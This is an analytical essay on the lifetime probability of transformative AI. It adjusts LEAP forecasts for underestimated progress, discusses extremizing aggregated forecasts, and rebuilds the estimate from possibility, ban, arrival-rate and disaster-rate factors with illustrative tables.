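If forecasters have been expecting AGI to take twice as long as it will, halving every wait from 2026 would correct LEAP's forecasts. The probability for 2174 would become the probability for 2100. LEAP gives 80% for 2100. If the other 20% is all for later arrival, with a 2% chance each year that AGI arrives if it hasn't already, the corrected probability for 2100 is 95%. If the other 20% is all for AGI never being built, the corrected probability is still 80%, because the correction only changes when AGI arrives, not whether it does.

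Faster progress therefore raises the probability that transformative AI is ever built only if it changes something besides the arrival date. It might, for example, leave less time for a disaster to happen first. Using Ord's figure of 0.07% a year for risks other than AI, doubling the yearly rate of arrival from 2% to 4% raises the chance that AI comes before disaster from 96.6% to 98.3%. Even immediate arrival could add only 3.4 percentage points to the original 96.6%.

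Faster progress can also make people more confident that the technology is possible. Suppose a reader gives this a 90% chance, and thinks the recent results were three times as likely if transformative AI is possible as if it isn't. Her new probability is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 3}{0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.96$$

The factor of three is the doubtful part, because how far someone should update depends on why she was skeptical. If she thought machines would never master conversation or find proofs, she should update strongly, since AI has apparently done both. She has much less reason to change her mind if her doubts are about tasks with few examples and slow feedback, because she would have expected high benchmark scores anyway.

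Success on benchmarks is also indirect evidence of economic change. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give clear feedback and rarely have to be done in parallel, unlike real AI research, which involves millions of lines of code. A researcher at Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

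The best reply to this objection is that forecasters badly underestimated AI revenue, and customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful. But revenue of $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected. So forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities and revenue would grow, but so far they have been roughly right about its effect on the whole economy, which would have to be much larger for AI to count as transformative.

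Rapid progress could even lower the probability that transformative AI is ever built, because governments are more likely to consider a lasting ban if AI alarms them. Lifland and colleagues reacted to METR's report by calling for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, though neither would have to be permanent.

### Extremizing

The other kind of caution, staying too close to 50%, has a standard correction called extremizing. It moves a group's combined forecast $p$ away from the middle:

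$$p' = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

The formula raises the odds to the power $k$. If $k$ is 1, the forecast stays the same, and larger values move it further from 50%. With $k = 2$, a forecast of 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, becomes 16 to 1, or 94%. A forecast of 20% falls to 6%, and a forecast of 50% doesn't change.

It makes sense to make a combined forecast more extreme than the individual ones when the forecasters know different things. Suppose two people both start from even odds on whether transformative AI will ever be built. One studies chips and the other studies brains, and each finds separate evidence that is four times as likely if it will be built as if it won't. Both say 80%. Someone who had all the evidence would multiply the two factors and get odds of 16 to 1, so the pair's combined forecast should be about 94%.

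If both people had found the same evidence in the same report, the right forecast would still be 80%, because the second person would add no new evidence. In an intermediate case, they might share evidence worth a factor of two and each have separate evidence worth another factor of two. Each would again say 80%, but the combined odds would be 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89% and a $k$ of 1.5.

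Forecasts of whether transformative AI will ever be built are much closer to the case of shared evidence. The main arguments, such as the existence of brains and the risk of nuclear war, have been public for years, and forecasters read each other's work. The formula also assumes that everyone starts at 50%. If forecasters instead started at 80% because of arguments they all knew, and learned nothing separately, their forecasts contain no independent evidence to add together.

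Some information is private. METR saw results from models that Anthropic hadn't released, and company leaders' better record in Todd's comparison suggests that they knew things other forecasters didn't. But this information is mostly about how fast AI will improve over the next year or two. It is little help in estimating whether a civilisation that failed to build transformative AI by 2100 would build it later, so a $k$ only slightly above 1 seems reasonable for the lifetime probability. At $k = 1.1$, an estimate of 80% becomes 82%.

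Extremizing can also work against the correction for forecasts that put AI too late. LEAP's answers convert to a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. With $k = 2$, these become 31% and 69%. The estimate for 2050 falls, although the recent record suggests that forecasters expect AI too late. The chance that AGI arrives between 2050 and 2065 almost doubles, from 20% to 38%, and nothing in the record justifies such confidence about the date.

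Epoch AI's data give a modest test of whether forecasters hedge too much. If they did, their 80% ranges should have contained the result more than 80% of the time. Across the seven questions in the table above, the ranges contained it 77% of the time on average, so they were if anything slightly too narrow. These were individuals' forecasts about the near future, so a group's forecast for 2100 could still be too cautious.

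Respondents to the same survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. All three ratings went up. One way to score these forecasts is to average the squared gaps between each probability and 100%, which gives 0.26, where lower is better. Extremizing with $k = 2$ would have worsened the score to 0.29, because the 30% forecast would have lost more accuracy than the other two gained combined. Three questions are too few to settle whether extremizing helps, but they show how it can hurt accuracy when a group leans the wrong way.

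### Rebuilding the estimate

Instead of adjusting the published 80%, one can build the lifetime probability from its two factors, possibility and permanent prevention. Let $f$ be the chance that transformative AI is possible and $s$ the chance that a lasting ban or stagnation prevents it if it is. Then, using the race between the yearly arrival rate $a$ and the yearly disaster rate $d$,

$$P(\text{ever built}) = f \times (1-s) \times \frac{a}{a+d}$$

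This treats bans, stagnation and disasters as independent, which they aren't quite. The inputs below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Input | Cautious | Central | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI is possible ($f$) | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| A lasting ban or stagnation prevents it ($s$) | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| Yearly rate at which it arrives ($a$) | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Yearly rate of permanently preventing disasters ($d$) | 0.25% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
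| **Probability that it is ever built** | **61%** | **90%** | **97%** |

Several of these numbers are based on earlier estimates. The cautious 10% chance that transformative AI is impossible is Davidson's initial weight. The central arrival rate is LEAP's 2% raised to 3%, because forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. The central disaster rate is Ord's estimate for risks other than AI, plus half of his estimate for AI, since weaker AI systems might cause a disaster. The confident disaster rate matches the XPT experts' forecast of extinction from causes other than AI. The figures for bans and stagnation have the weakest basis. A one-in-three chance of a worldwide ban, with a 0.1% chance each year that the ban lapses, would give roughly the cautious 15%.

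To find out which input matters most, one can keep three of them at their central values and change the fourth:

| Input changed | Result with its cautious value | Result with its confident value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting ban or stagnation | 79% | 92% | 13 points |
| Possibility | 84% | 92% | 8 points |
| Arrival rate | 84% | 92% | 8 points |
| Disaster rate | 87% | 93% | 6 points |

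With these ranges, the chance of a lasting ban or stagnation affects the result most. The chance that transformative AI is possible would matter as much if its cautious value were about 85% instead of 90%, and someone who thinks no ban could outlast a century would rank it first. Still, forecasters have no track record on whether a ban could last for centuries, and their record on benchmarks doesn't help answer that.

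The recent underestimates mainly concern the arrival rate. Doubling that rate from 3% to 6% raises the central result only from 90% to 92%, while raising the chance of a lasting ban or stagnation from 3% to 14% lowers it to 80%.

A reader who can't decide between the three columns and weights them equally gets 83%. She could arrive close to the published figures by taking the cautious inputs seriously, without deliberately lowering her answer or copying anyone. To go much higher, she would need a reason to give the cautious column less than a third of the weight.
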